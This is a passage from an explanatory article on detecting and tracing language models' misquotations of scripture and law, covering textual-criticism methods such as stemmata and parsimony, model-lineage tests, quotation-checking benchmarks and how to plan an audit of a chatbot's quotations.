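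The remaining errors mostly concerned conventions. Six of the successful programs, all written on the same day, missed the same seven events, five of which involved a single spelling rule. The programs also differed from the reviewer on whether a corrected mistake should include both attempts or only the first. A guide for coding quotations would need similar rules, such as whether to count it as an addition when a model puts the customary opening formula, "In the name of God", before a Qur'an verse that does not include it.

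### Errors that make sense

Researchers have also tried to find scribal errors without a correct text to compare them with. Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Logion*, trained a language model on premodern Greek and used it to look for words that seemed out of place. For a word $w_i$ in a context $w_{-i}$, they calculated

$\rho_i=\frac{p(w_i\mid w_{-i})}{\max_{w\in W_k(w_i)}p(w\mid w_{-i})}$

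The numerator is the probability of the word in the text, and the denominator is the probability of the most likely alternative within $k$ character changes of it. A very low ratio means that a small change would make the text much more likely, so the word may be an error.

To test this, they changed one character in each of 615 paragraphs, always producing another real word. The altered word had the lowest ratio in its paragraph 90.5% of the time. Real errors were much harder to detect. Brooks, Haubold and colleagues (2024), in *An Annotated Dataset of Errors in Premodern Greek*, took the 1,000 most suspicious words from part of the works of Michael Psellos, an eleventh-century Byzantine author. A specialist spent more than 100 hours checking them and confirmed 217 errors: 61 by scribes, 114 from printed editions and 42 from digitisation.

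Each detector then scored words for how likely they were to be errors. The measure was the chance that a real error scored higher than a correct word, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best detector reached 0.75 for digitisation errors and 0.71 for printing errors, but only 0.59 for scribal errors. GPT-4, now an old model, scored close to 0.5 on all three.

Brooks and colleagues suggest that the most insidious errors survive because they make logical sense. That probably explains part of the lower score on scribal errors, but uncertain labels may also have contributed. The specialist could confirm a printing error by checking the manuscripts, whereas identifying a scribal error required scholarly judgement, and the dataset treats those labels as preliminary. A 2025 description of Logion in *Artificial Intelligence* calls it equally effective at recognising all three kinds of error,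 which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 scores.

This approach is even less suited to language models' misquotations. Cowen-Breen and colleagues caution that scribes' errors may tend towards easier readings, which would make the wrong word more probable than the right one. A model's misquotations at temperature 0 will rarely contain a word that the same model rates as improbable, so a search for unlikely words could well miss Llama's "begotten".

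## Tracing where a wrong reading came from

Logion checks one copy at a time, so it can miss a plausible error. Comparing several copies reveals the errors they share, which textual critics use to draw a stemma, or family tree of the copies. Shared errors might also show where a model's misquotation came from, if they are unusual enough.

### The common-error method

Scholars usually name the method after the German classicist Karl Lachmann (1793–1851), although many others helped develop it. Paul Maas, another German classicist, set it out almost as an algorithm in 1927. Its central rule is that if two manuscripts share an error that two scribes were unlikely to make separately, both probably go back to a copy that already had it. Agreement in a correct reading isn't evidence of shared descent, because any number of scribes can copy a word correctly from different sources.

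Roelli's *Handbook of Stemmatology* (2020) illustrates this with Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius, which survives in three main manuscripts. Two of them have *actibus* where it makes no sense, while the third correctly has *ac talibus* ("and such"). The two faulty manuscripts therefore probably share a lost ancestor. Both also have the common word *nimium* where Seneca wrote the rare *mimum*, a kind of stage show. This is much weaker evidence of a shared ancestor, since two scribes could easily have made the same change separately, each replacing a rare word with a familiar one that looks similar.

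All three manuscripts have a form of *fama* ("fame") in place of *Faba*, part of the name of a vulgar farce. The handbook treats this as a sign that all three descend from one faulty copy, but the scribes could have separately replaced this obscure word with a familiar one too. A large part of the story also seems to be missing at the same point in all three, which is better evidence that they share a source.

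A useful error must also be hard to correct. If a slip is obvious, a later scribe may fix it, and that scribe's copy will then seem to belong to a different family.

Errors can also rule out a source. The oldest of Seneca's manuscripts has garbled words in a line that the other two give correctly. Those two were probably not copied from it, because a scribe could hardly have guessed the correct words.

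Once editors have a stemma, or family tree of the manuscripts, they count branches instead of copies. Five manuscripts that descend from one lost copy provide only as much evidence as that copy would. Likewise, the six models that wrote "have drunk" in Obadiah 1:16 may be six independent witnesses, or only one if they all got the reading from the same source.

### The tree with the fewest changes

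Many computer methods for building stemmata come from evolutionary biology. One of the most common, maximum parsimony, looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes to explain all the variants.

Suppose four models quote an old town rule, "The porter closes the north gate at dusk, and the warden shall keep the key." They differ from it at four places. In the last column, 0 means that the reading matches the reference text and 1 that it doesn't:

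| Text | Place 1 | Place 2 | Place 3 | Place 4 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference text | porter | north | dusk | shall | 0000 |
| P | miller | bridge | dusk | shall | 1100 |
| Q | miller | bridge | dusk | must | 1101 |
| R | miller | north | noon | shall | 1010 |
| S | porter | north | dusk | must | 0001 |

Brackets can represent a tree. In (S,(R,(P,Q))), P and Q are closest to each other, R is their next nearest relative, and S is the most distant. Each branching point represents a lost text, and the program assigns it wording that minimizes the total number of changes.

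On this tree, "miller" arises once, in a lost ancestor of P, Q and R. "Bridge" arises once, in a later ancestor of P and Q, and "noon" arises once, in R. "Must" has to arise twice, in Q and in S, so the tree needs five changes in total.

The tree ((Q,S),(P,R)) pairs Q with S, so "must" arises only once. But "miller" and "bridge" now arise twice each, and "noon" brings the total to six changes. There are fifteen possible trees with two-way branching and the reference text as the root. Only (S,(R,(P,Q))) needs five changes, while seven trees need six and seven need seven.

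A lead of one change is small, and this count treats every change as equally informative. A lawyer's clerk or a language model could easily write "must" for "shall", but "miller" for "porter" is a strange mistake to make twice. If a change at place 4 counts as $w$ and every other change counts as 1, the totals are

$(S,(R,(P,Q))):\; 3+2w \qquad\qquad ((Q,S),(P,R)):\; 5+w$

and the gap between them is $2-w$. At full weight the gap is 1. If "must" counts for a quarter of a change, the totals are 3.5 and 5.25, and the gap widens to 1.75. The tree that pairs Q with S would win only if "must" counted for more than twice as much as "miller". Researchers need to set such weights before they see the trees, or they can choose whichever weights give the tree they expected.

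Roelli and Dieter Bachmann devised a way to set the weights automatically by comparing the places two at a time. If every change happened once and every text had a single source, two places could show at most three of the four combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only places 1 and 4 and places 2 and 4 show all four, so place 3 agrees with three other places, places 1 and 2 with two each, and place 4 with one. The method would therefore give "must" the lowest weight without using any knowledge of English. But because it favours the majority, it would also discount "must" if that were the one reading Q and S had really inherited together.

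P has no errors of its own on the winning tree, so Q could be a direct copy of P with one new mistake. The readings fit equally well if P and Q both copied a lost text, so we can't tell from the wording which happened.

Larger groups are much harder to sort. Hoenen (2022), in *Can the Language of the Collation Be Translated into the Language of the Stemma?*, puts the number of possible trees for ten manuscripts at 102,515,201,984. For more than about a dozen texts, parsimony programs normally search only some of the trees, so they may miss the best one.

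### Artificial traditions

To test such methods, researchers need copies whose true history they know. The University of Helsinki's *Tradition, artificial* describes how such copies are made. People copy a text by hand from one another's copies, often in a language that is not their first, as many medieval scribes did. The work is slow, and by 2015 the largest such collections had only slightly over a hundred copies.

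For a collection called Heinrichi, University of Helsinki researchers had 17 volunteers copy an old Finnish poem about the death of Bishop Henry with pencil and paper. They then withheld some of the copies, to imitate the loss of manuscripts, and challenged others to reconstruct the tree. Two smaller collections used an English translation of the German poem *Parzival* and a French translation of a Swedish essay, *Notre besoin*. University of Helsinki scored several standard methods on all three:

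| Method | Heinrichi | *Parzival* | *Notre besoin* |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHM | 76.0% | 79.9% | 76.9% |
| Maximum parsimony | 74.4% | 77.8% | 74.5% |
| Neighbour joining | 64.4% | 81.5% | 76.2% |
| Least squares | 64.2% | 81.5% | 70.2% |

RHM, named after its inventors Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki, resembles parsimony but compares stretches of about ten words, so a small change of spelling counts for less than a new word. Neighbour joining and least squares use only the overall distance between each pair of copies. In 2009 Teemu Roos and Tuomas Heikkilä compared ten methods on these collections. Roos writes in Roelli's handbook that RHM and parsimony did best, especially on large and complex collections, but that firmer conclusions would need more comparisons. In the table, the two distance methods were ahead on *Parzival*, which supports his caution.

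The challenge also included a real text, the Latin legend of St Henry, in 52 surviving versions. An expert judged that neither of the two entries for it was plausible and useful.

Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, reran many methods on Heinrichi. The scoring rule takes every group of three copies and checks whether the proposed tree agrees with the true one about which of two copies is closer to the third. According to University of Helsinki, a "tree" with no branches at all would get slightly more than 50%. Neighbour joining scored 67.9, parsimony 81.7, and Jurczak's own method between 79.1 and 82.3. (These scores are on a different scale from those in the table.)

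Jurczak's method treats each shared reading as a vote for a family of manuscripts, then finds the set of families that has the most votes and fits on one tree. In the town rule, "miller" counts as a vote for P, Q and R as a family, "bridge" for P and Q, and "must" for Q and S. The last family overlaps the other two without fitting inside either, so the method drops it and gets the same tree as parsimony. The method is no more accurate than parsimony on Heinrichi, but it lists the readings for and against every branch, so an editor can check them.

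Jurczak also gave fifteen language models the readings and asked them to group the anonymously labelled manuscripts. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 83.3 on Heinrichi over the three main runs, level with the best specialised methods. The other models that returned a tree were 7 to 30 points behind Jurczak's method. The models' reasons were less reliable than one would expect from the best trees. Eight models cited 306 pieces of evidence, of which only 63% held for every manuscript named.

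### Bédier's two-branched trees

In 1928 the French medievalist Joseph Bédier reported that 105 of the 110 stemmata he had collected from editions of French texts divided into exactly two branches at the top, a suspiciously high proportion.

An editor has more freedom with two independent branches than with three. With three, the reading that two branches share usually settles the matter, but with only two, the editor has to choose whenever they disagree. Bédier suspected that editors first found three or more branches and then merged them until two remained.

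Jurczak found the same pattern in two series of Latin editions, where 90 of the 94 stemmata with a clear top division split into two branches. The loss of manuscripts can reduce a tree with many branches to one with two, but published models of copying and loss predict two branches in only about 57% to 77% of cases. Three editors drew 70 of the 94 stemmata, so the count may partly reflect their habits.

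Jurczak then tested fourteen of these top divisions against the variants printed in the editions. The variants supported four divisions, contradicted four, and were inconclusive for the other six. The editors still did much better than chance, since the variants contradicted most random divisions into branches of the same sizes. Their success came from the smaller families lower down the tree, which the variants usually supported well. An edition prints only some of the variants, so a failed test doesn't prove that the editor was wrong about the manuscripts.

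Chance agreement between copies is one cause of false two-way splits, and it matters especially for language models. Suppose three scribes copy the same lost manuscript independently. The true tree has three equal branches, but two of the scribes may happen to make the same mistake. A program that keeps every family it can fit will then pair those two. Such coincidences are more likely in longer texts. Jurczak recommends accepting a family only if it has more support than chance agreements would produce.

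Grouping the copies of a text is a separate problem from working out where the original belongs in the tree. Bédier first met these difficulties when editing the *Lai de l'Ombre*, a short medieval poem in seven manuscripts. Its variants clearly show which manuscripts belong together, but two of the three published classifications fit that grouping and differ mainly in where they place the original. Choosing between them depends on which readings an editor considers original. For model quotations, the reference text usually settles which reading is original.

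### Matching an output to an edition

Tracing a misquotation can mean asking which edition its wording follows, whether a particular earlier misquotation was its source, or whether the model that wrote it descends from another model. These questions are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence.

To identify the edition a quotation came from, a checker needs only the places where the candidate editions differ. Lachmann's method uses only errors as evidence, but these differences don't have to be errors. For example, "I shall not be in want" separates the 1984 NIV from the 2011 NIV, although both are genuine translations of Psalm 23.

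A match shows which edition has the same wording as the output, but the model may never have seen that edition. It could have learned the verse from sermons or websites that quote it.

If scholars already have a tree of the editions, the checker can try to place the output on it, which is much easier than building a new tree. Hoenen tested a neural network for this with the *Parzival* copies. The network learned from 20 of the 21 copies and their known tree, then estimated where the remaining one belonged. Hoenen repeated this for each of the twelve copies that nobody had copied further, and the network placed about 9.5 of them correctly, counting a tie as half. The network has to learn each text's tree separately, so one trained on *Parzival* would need retraining for the Bible.

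The Obadiah quotations from Kaiser's test show how wording shared through a Bible edition can be mistaken for a family relationship between models. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash share "swallow", while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku share "mountain". These two groups overlap, so no family tree can fit both unless the same change happened more than once. A program that built a tree from these words would also place models from rival companies side by side and separate Gemini 1.5 Flash from the other two Gemini models. The King James Version has both words, so the models more likely picked them up from it or a similar translation than from each other.

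### Matching an output to a known misquotation

Suppose a web page misquotes the town rule with "miller", and a model later does the same. The useful measure is how much more likely the reading is if the model learned it from the page:

$\Lambda=\frac{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{learned from the page})}{P(\text{reading}\mid\text{not learned from the page})}$

If models that had never seen the page would write "must" 30% of the time, finding "must" in an output can make the page at most 3.3 times more likely to be the source. If they would write "miller" once in 10,000 answers, finding "miller" could make the page up to 10,000 times more likely to be the source. Models trained before the page appeared can give a rough estimate of how often a model would write each word without having seen the page.

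Several shared errors are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are independent. If the page replaces a whole phrase, counting each word as a separate error overstates the evidence.

Even if a model's quotation shares a rare error with a particular page, that page may not be the model's source, because the page may repeat an error from another text. A model has probably seen a common misquotation, such as "money is the root of all evil", on thousands of pages, so looking for a single source makes little sense.

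Errors missing from the output are also harder to interpret than errors missing from a manuscript. If a suspected source page has three strange mistakes and the model's output repeats only one, the page may still be the source of that mistake, because the model could have learned the rest of the sentence from correct copies. A textual critic comparing manuscripts would doubt that the page was the source. If the training data is public, searching it for the wrong wording is a better first step than inferring the source from shared and missing errors.

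### Whether one model descends from another

Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, merging it with others, or compressing it. They don't always disclose this, which matters when a licence restricts reuse. In *Stemma*, Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) use the reasoning of textual critics to test whether two models are related. They treat the models as witnesses (copies of a text) and multiple-choice questions as places in that text, then compare the models' answers.

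The test uses 40 exam questions that the source model gets wrong, selected from 3,000. For each one, the source model must give the same wrong answer when the options are reordered and must clearly prefer it to the others. An unrelated model must rarely give that answer. The suspect model then answers the 40 questions with the options in four different orders, and the result is the number of those 160 answers that match the source model's mistakes.

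The benchmark had 56 public models from seven families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Of the 770 pairs tested, 98 were related. Zhang, Safronov and Martin also measured how much each step in choosing the questions helped. In this table, AUC is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one:

| Questions used | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
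| 40 at random | 0.751 | 14.3% |
| 40 that the source gets wrong | 0.844 | 43.9% |
| 40 wrong answers that are also stable, clear and uncommon | 0.948 | 67.4% |
| The best 40 of those | 0.967 | 87.8% |

Switching to questions that the source gets wrong tripled the number of related pairs found, which is good evidence that Lachmann's rule works for models, at least with answers to exam questions. Choosing unusual mistakes helped even more.

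The method also worked when the suspect model had different instructions, retrieved documents or sampling settings. In that experiment, it found 93.5% of the related pairs among the 1,260 tested, at the same false alarm rate.

But the test shows only that two models belong to the same family. Zhang, Safronov and Martin counted two models as related if they came from the same family, including models that developers had separately adapted from one base. A high score therefore can't show which model came first, or whether either descends from the other. An investigator would need release dates and development records to establish that.

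False alarms also matter more when related models are rare. If one suspect in a hundred is related to the source, a test with these error rates would flag about 0.88 related models and 0.99 unrelated ones per hundred, so fewer than half of its alarms would be correct. Zhang, Safronov and Martin advise against using the score as the sole basis for an accusation. They also did not test models deliberately altered to avoid detection.

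A competing method in the same experiments is closer to comparing quotations. It gives two models the beginnings of 5,000 sentences and counts how often they continue with the same token. When both models received plain text, it scored an AUC of 0.988, compared with 0.965 for Stemma. When each model received text in its recommended format, which for many meant a chat format, the competing method's AUC fell to 0.556. Exact wording can evidently provide strong evidence of a model's ancestry, but changing the prompt format can hide it. Anyone who compares quotations from several models should therefore keep the prompts as similar as possible.

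Two related models may share a misquotation because both inherited it from their common base, or because each learned it later from the same website, so knowing that they are related doesn't establish where it came from.

### Mixed descent

A tree gives every text one parent, but some scribes used two manuscripts. Such a scribe might copy mainly from one and take a few readings from the other, so the new copy shares some errors with each. Maas thought the method had no remedy for such mixing, which the classicist Martin West later called "a normal state of affairs".

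Mixed descent can leave a recognisable pattern. The nineteenth-century historian Theodor Mommsen divided the manuscripts of Jordanes' history of the Goths into three groups and put manuscript A in the first. Jurczak found that A shares 22 substantial departures from Mommsen's text with the first group alone, 22 with the second alone, 34 with the third alone, and 37 with the second and third together. A later editor had already given A its own branch and concluded that its text was mixed, but Jurczak read that edition only after getting these results. Jurczak's method can flag such a manuscript, but it draws a tree with one parent for each text.

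In the town rule, Q could be a mixture too. If it follows P but takes "must" from S, every change happens only once, and the total falls from five to four. Adding a second parent can never increase the number of changes, so a program that didn't penalize each extra parent would find mixed descent everywhere. The four quotations also aren't enough to tell whether the "must" in Q came from S or arose independently.

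Some programs allow a text to have two parents. According to Roelli, one called PhyloDAG works reliably with up to 20 or 30 surviving texts. It assumes that the copyist chose between the two sources separately at every place, but scribes often followed one source for a long stretch.

A famous verse may appear thousands of times in a language model's training data, in many versions. A recitation from memory would therefore have far more than two parents, and a textual critic would say that almost every one is of mixed descent. The method should work better for an obscure passage that the model has seen in only a few copies, though models are also less likely to remember such passages.

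### Likely words and unstable answers

Independent scribes rarely make the same strange mistake, but independently trained language models may often produce the same wrong word because they are built to predict likely ones.

Suppose three unrelated models quote a passage with ten difficult places, and at each place every model has a 30% chance of writing the same tempting wrong word. The chance that exactly two of them share the error at a given place is $3\times0.3^2\times0.7$, or 19%. Over ten places, the chance of at least one such agreement is 88%, so a tree-building program would find a "family" among the unrelated models most of the time. If each error had a 1% chance, as an odd slip by a scribe might, the chance of at least one agreement would be 0.3%.

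Weighting helps only if the weights reflect which wrong readings models easily produce. An expert might think "miller" a strange substitute for "porter", even though many models have learned it from the same popular story. The best check is how often models known to be unrelated produce the reading. Stemma does this with its background model, although a single background model can't represent all the mistakes that unrelated models share.

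A manuscript's text is also fixed, whereas a model may answer differently each time. If Q writes "must" in only half its answers, the conflict in the town rule disappears in the other half, and the best tree needs four changes instead of five. A researcher who collected one answer from each model could get either result.

Running the models at temperature 0 makes the answers more stable, but it hides how close the model came to producing another word. Asking many times and recording how often each reading occurs is more informative. A reading that appears in 95% of one model's answers and 90% of another's is better evidence than one that each model produced once.

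### A controlled test

A convincing test would need models whose sources are known, as the Finnish volunteers' sources were. Researchers could write passages that exist nowhere else and make a branching family of altered versions, with both easy changes such as "must" and strange ones such as "miller". They would train models on different versions and ask each to recite the passages many times. Someone who saw only the answers would then try to work out which version each model had learned.

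To separate the influence of the text from that of the model, researchers could take two unrelated base models and train one copy of each on version A and another on version B. The errors come from the text if the four sets of answers group by version, and mainly from the model if they group by base model.

Two further groups of models would help measure the main obstacles. One, trained only on the correct text, would show how often the same errors arise independently. The other, trained on both versions, would show whether the method can detect mixed descent. Repeating the experiment with altered versions of a famous verse would test whether the errors can still be traced when the training data also contains thousands of genuine copies.

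A test could use less compute by skipping the training and having models copy passages from their input. Pompei, Loreto and Tria (2018) built Copystree, an online game that records who copied what as players make successive copies of a text. Models could replace the players in a similar set-up. This would show whether tree-building works on the errors models make when copying, but not whether it can trace what they learned in training.

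None of the experiments described here tests the method on model quotations in this way. Jurczak used manuscripts, and Zhang, Safronov and Martin used multiple-choice answers. The telephone-game experiments have a known history, but they followed texts along chains and did not involve reconstructing a branching tree from the results.

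## Checking quotations and auditing a system

A checker can catch a misquotation without knowing what caused it. It needs only the source text and a way to tell which words in an answer are presented as a quotation, though either can be hard to get.

### Finding, judging and correcting quotations

IslamicEval 2025 tested whether programs could check quotations from the Qur'an and hadith. Mubarak and colleagues gave entrants Arabic answers written by language models. The programs had three tasks: mark every passage presented as a verse or hadith, decide whether each quotation was correct, and supply the right text for the faulty ones. The table compares the best score on each task with a baseline, the score a program would get by giving the same answer every time.

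| Task | Best entry | Score | Baseline | Baseline answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding quotations (F1) | Burhan AI | 90.06% | 36.17% | The text contains no quotations |
| Judging them (accuracy) | TCE | 89.82% | 70.00% | Every quotation is correct |
| Correcting them (accuracy) | HUMAIN | 68.18% | 67.52% | No error can be corrected |

The F1 score for finding quotations counts characters, so a program that marks half a verse gets partial credit. Burhan AI's winning entry used a language model that could run code. The Isnad AI team trained its system on genuine verses and hadiths placed between stock phrases such as "God Almighty said", and scored only 66.97%. Matching exact phrases is also unreliable, because ordinary Arabic shares many expressions with the Qur'an. *Context-Aware Extraction of Quranic References* describes distinguishing deliberate references from chance overlap as a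 central difficulty.

Even a program that only marks quotations can change them. *HUMAIN at IslamicEval 2025 Shared Task 1* (Omayrah, Alkhereyf and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which a language model rewrites the whole answer with brackets around each quotation. The model sometimes adds, drops or alters words, so the program aligns the rewritten answer with the original and marks the quotations in the original.

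To judge a quotation, TCE's program searched for the most likely verse or hadith and had a language model compare the two. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 570 quotations in which TCE's program gave 58 wrong verdicts and the baseline gave 171. They don't show how many of the 58 were missed misquotations and how many were false alarms.

Omayrah and colleagues compared strict and tolerant matching on a smaller development set. For the Qur'an, accepting a similarity of 0.9 raised accuracy from 88% to 91%, which they attribute to spelling differences in the same verse. For hadith, tolerant matching lowered accuracy from 85% to 75%.

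Accepting any match score above 0.9 is risky for exact quotations, because the First Amendment without its "no" still scores about 0.95 on ROUGE-L F1, a similar measure. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system for assessing how new a scientific paper's ideas are, only requires a score above 0.6 to treat a quotation as verified. For scripture and law, it is safer to remove known spelling differences and then require an exact match.

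### Why correction barely beat giving up

HUMAIN's correction score is only 0.66 percentage points above the baseline. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 308 faulty quotations, of which HUMAIN's program handled 210 correctly. About 208 of the 308 were invented, so a program that declared every error uncorrectable would have been right about those.

This doesn't mean that the program repaired only two quotations. Suppose it repaired $c$ of the roughly 100 quotations that had a source, and correctly rejected $u$ of the 208 inventions. Then

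$c+u=210,\qquad 208-u=c-2$

The left side of the second equation is the number of inventions the program failed to reject. If it repaired 50 quotations, it must have failed to reject 48 inventions, presumably replacing them with real verses or hadiths.

Such a false repair may be worse than leaving the error alone, because the reader now sees authentic scripture while the surrounding argument still depends on the invented words. A safer tool would flag the quotation, show the nearest passage beside it and let the reader decide whether they are the same.

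HUMAIN's program first looks for an exact match, then for a long enough common subsequence, and finally ranks the candidates by similarity of meaning. The ranking step raised accuracy from 60.13% to 72.74% on the development set, but added only about two percentage points on the test set. Omayrah and colleagues found that invented verses were especially difficult when they shared just one or two common words with a real one, and suggest that it may be better to offer no correction in those cases.

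The strict scoring also lowered the results, because a correction had to match the complete reference text, including most vowel signs. Some failed repairs may have been close. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a later Arabic competition, tests whether systems can detect false answers and choose correct ones, so it doesn't show whether newer systems repair quotations better.

### Synonyms in legal briefs

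In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested a harder version of the search problem, in which the checker has to find the source. Their dataset, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 short legal texts. One thousand are excerpts from American appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the other 300 are statements by language models about what courts decided.

The excerpts contained five kinds of deliberate error: invented citations, mismatched case names, wrong page numbers, misquotations and false accounts of what a court held. For the misquotations, a language model replaced one or two words with synonyms. In one quotation, it changed "falls within those carve-outs" to "resides within those exclusions". The meaning hardly changes, so a reader who knows the law has little reason to be suspicious.

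The models in this table could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.8 here.

| System | Misquotations found | All errors found (recall) | Flags that were right (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.2% | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6% | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code | 71.7% | 62.8% | 76.1% |
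| Qwen3.6-27B | 64.3% | 65.0% | 28.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 42.9% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 41.1% | 12.0% |

GPT-5 detected misquotations at an excellent rate, but the percentage is consistent with a test of only 42, of which it found 40. About three in five of its flags across all five kinds of error were false alarms. The models did not label the kind of error they had found, so no one can tell from the results how many correct quotations GPT-5 flagged as misquotations.

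As with the test for related models, precision drops when real cases are rarer. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain a planted error, which is probably far more than in ordinary briefs. If a share $\pi$ of quotations is wrong, and a checker flags a share $r$ of the wrong ones and a share $f$ of the correct ones, then

$\text{precision}=\frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}$

A checker that flags 95% of wrong quotations and 5% of correct ones has a precision of 86% when a quarter of quotations are wrong, but only 28% when one in fifty is. A law firm whose drafters rarely misquote would therefore get mostly false alarms from it.

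The GPT-5 checker also found more than ten mistakes that the original lawyers seem to have made before ChatGPT existed. One brief quoted "jurisdiction over all" where the source had "jurisdiction of all". People misquote too, so a comparison with human drafters would show whether using a model makes a brief less accurate.

### False alarms from missing sources

A checker cannot tell whether a quotation is wrong if it cannot find the source. In the LePhantomCite test, CourtListener returned no result for 132 correct citations, mostly because its database is incomplete. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these citations as false, while GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. GPT-5 did better partly because it checked other sources, such as later opinions that cited the same case, and confirmed 40 of the citations that way.

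A checker needs a third verdict, "source not found", besides "match" and "mismatch". It should also report when it stopped before finishing. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson attribute 36.7% of the missed errors they examined to GPT-5's limit of 30 steps per excerpt. If the report lists only problems, readers can mistake an unchecked quotation for an approved one.

The way a program stores a text can also cause false alarms. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) searched for 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals in the descriptions they were supposed to come from, and found 90.12% of them word for word. Some of the failures were correct quotations containing quotation marks, because the stored version had a backslash before each mark. Others came from a different part of the database. The failure rate of nearly 10% therefore overestimates misquotation.

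Sorting the quotations that fail an exact match helps to separate formatting differences, faithful paraphrases and fabrications. In *VetScore* (2026), a test of answers to veterinary questions, only 42% of the excerpts quoted by Mistral Small 4 matched their source exactly. A language model sorted the failures of all six models tested, and most were formatting differences or faithful paraphrases. A faithful paraphrase may be good enough for veterinary advice, but in a quoted statute it is silent drift.

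Models often miss wrong page references. About a fifth of the opinions that the LePhantomCite systems retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and GPT-5 found only 52.8% of the wrong page references. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, made the task easier by giving models the cited page and asking whether it supported the claim. The models caught 93–100% of citations to the wrong case, but only 37–61% of citations to the wrong page of the right opinion. They often accepted a wrong page because it was on the same topic.

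Stricter models caught more wrong pages but also rejected more valid citations. In Verma's test on court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong pages and rejected 34.9% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and rejected 4.1%.

Checking a direct quotation doesn't require this kind of judgement. Verma describes a filing that correctly cites a real case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, but attributes to it the sentence "The duty to supervise is nondelegable." A plain text search of the opinion shows that the sentence isn't there. It makes sense to have a language model locate the opinion and ordinary code compare the words.

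### Letting software supply the words

Mubarak and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent misquotations while the model is writing its answer, rather than repair them later. The most direct method is for the model to give only a reference, such as "Qur'an 2:255", and for software to insert the stored text, so that the model cannot change the wording.

Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues (2026), in *Fanar-Sadiq*, describe a public question-answering system for Islam that works this way. When a user asks for a verse, the program:

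1. reads the chapter and verse numbers from the request
2. matches the chapter name against the 114 chapters, allowing for spelling differences
3. checks that the verse number exists
4. fetches the text from a database and adds a link to it

If the reference is invalid, the user gets an error message instead of an invented verse. The model can also call this tool while explaining a religious ruling, which Abbas and colleagues say prevents "paraphrase drift".

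In the Malaysian test by Alghifari and colleagues, small models that looked verses up in a database reached a preliminary accuracy of over 95%. The remaining errors could come from models requesting the wrong verse, which would not be drift, or from drift when models retype the retrieved text instead of letting the software display it.

Another method is to let the model write the quotation and then check it. *quran-validator*, a free software library on Packagist, includes instructions for the model to wrap every Qur'an quotation in a tag that gives its reference. The software compares the tagged text with its copy of all 6,236 verses and can replace inexact wording with the stored text. The library's original author also runs a public leaderboard of how accurately models quote the Qur'an.

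This depends on the model using the tags. The library also looks for Arabic text after phrases such as "Allah says". It can search for untagged verses too, but this search reports only text that passes as a complete verse. The library could therefore miss a misquoted verse that has no tag and no introductory phrase. Another feature lists words that never occur in the Qur'an. It would miss *wahid* in place of *ahad* in verse 112:1, because both words occur elsewhere in the Qur'an.

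### What can still go wrong

If a model writes the wrong database query, the system can insert the exact text of a verse the user didn't ask for, and a check of the wording alone would pass it. Abbas and colleagues tested how well models turn requests into database queries. A model trained for the job got all 62 retrieval requests right, while their general model got 39 right without examples and 59 with five examples in the prompt.

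The system also has to send the request to the database. Fanar-Sadiq first sorts each question into one of nine types, and it chose the right type for 90.1% of 700 test questions. If it classifies a request for a verse as a general question, a model may generate the verse instead of looking it up. Hadith quotations are harder to protect, and Abbas and colleagues list better checking of them as future work.

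The database may also hold the wrong version of a law or translation. Each stored text therefore needs a label with its edition or the dates it was in force, and the answer should display that label. Someone has to proofread the database, because the software will repeat any typo whenever it quotes that passage.

A quotation that is exact but misleadingly cut is harder to detect automatically. Psalm 14:1 in the King James Version begins "The fool hath said in his heart, There is no God." An answer that quotes only the last four words passes any search for exact text. Inserting whole verses or subsections by default reduces this risk, and so does linking to the passage in context. Neither helps much if a statute's qualification is in another section.

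A correct quotation can accompany a false claim. In an example from Mushtaq and colleagues, the Fanar model cited Qur'an 2:282 as support for equal testimony by men and women. Their checking program found that the verse concerns financial testimony and does not support the claim. The link in the answer also led to a different verse, 65:2, which is about divorce.

In the clinical guideline test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, the best model gave an exact quotation that fully supported the claim only 78.3% of the time. Telling models that the quotations must support every point improved the results for most of them but did not eliminate the failures. A system that inserts exact quotations still needs a separate check on the accompanying claims.

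### Planning an audit

Checking a quotation protects the reader of that answer, while an audit estimates how often the whole system misquotes. In an audit, the choice of passages therefore matters as much as how the quotations are compared with the source.

Suppose a Bible publisher wants to audit a chatbot's quotations from the 2011 NIV. The auditors first save a dated copy of the reference text and decide which differences to ignore. They might ignore the style of quotation marks but count capitals, so that "Lord" does not pass for "LORD". They record the model's exact version, its settings, any standing instructions, and whether it can search the web. They keep the 1984 NIV and other translations at hand to recognise quotations from the wrong edition or translation, which still count as failures.

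The auditors then choose passages that vary in fame and length. They could measure fame by how often a large collection of websites or sermons cites each verse. Measuring it by the tested model's own familiarity with the verse would be circular. Three levels of fame and two lengths make six groups, and 50 passages in each group make 300.

Equal groups are good for comparing famous passages with obscure ones, but they don't represent what people ask for. If $w_h$ is the share of real requests that fall in group $h$, and $p_h$ is the error rate in that group, the overall rate for users is

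$p=\sum_h w_h\,p_h$

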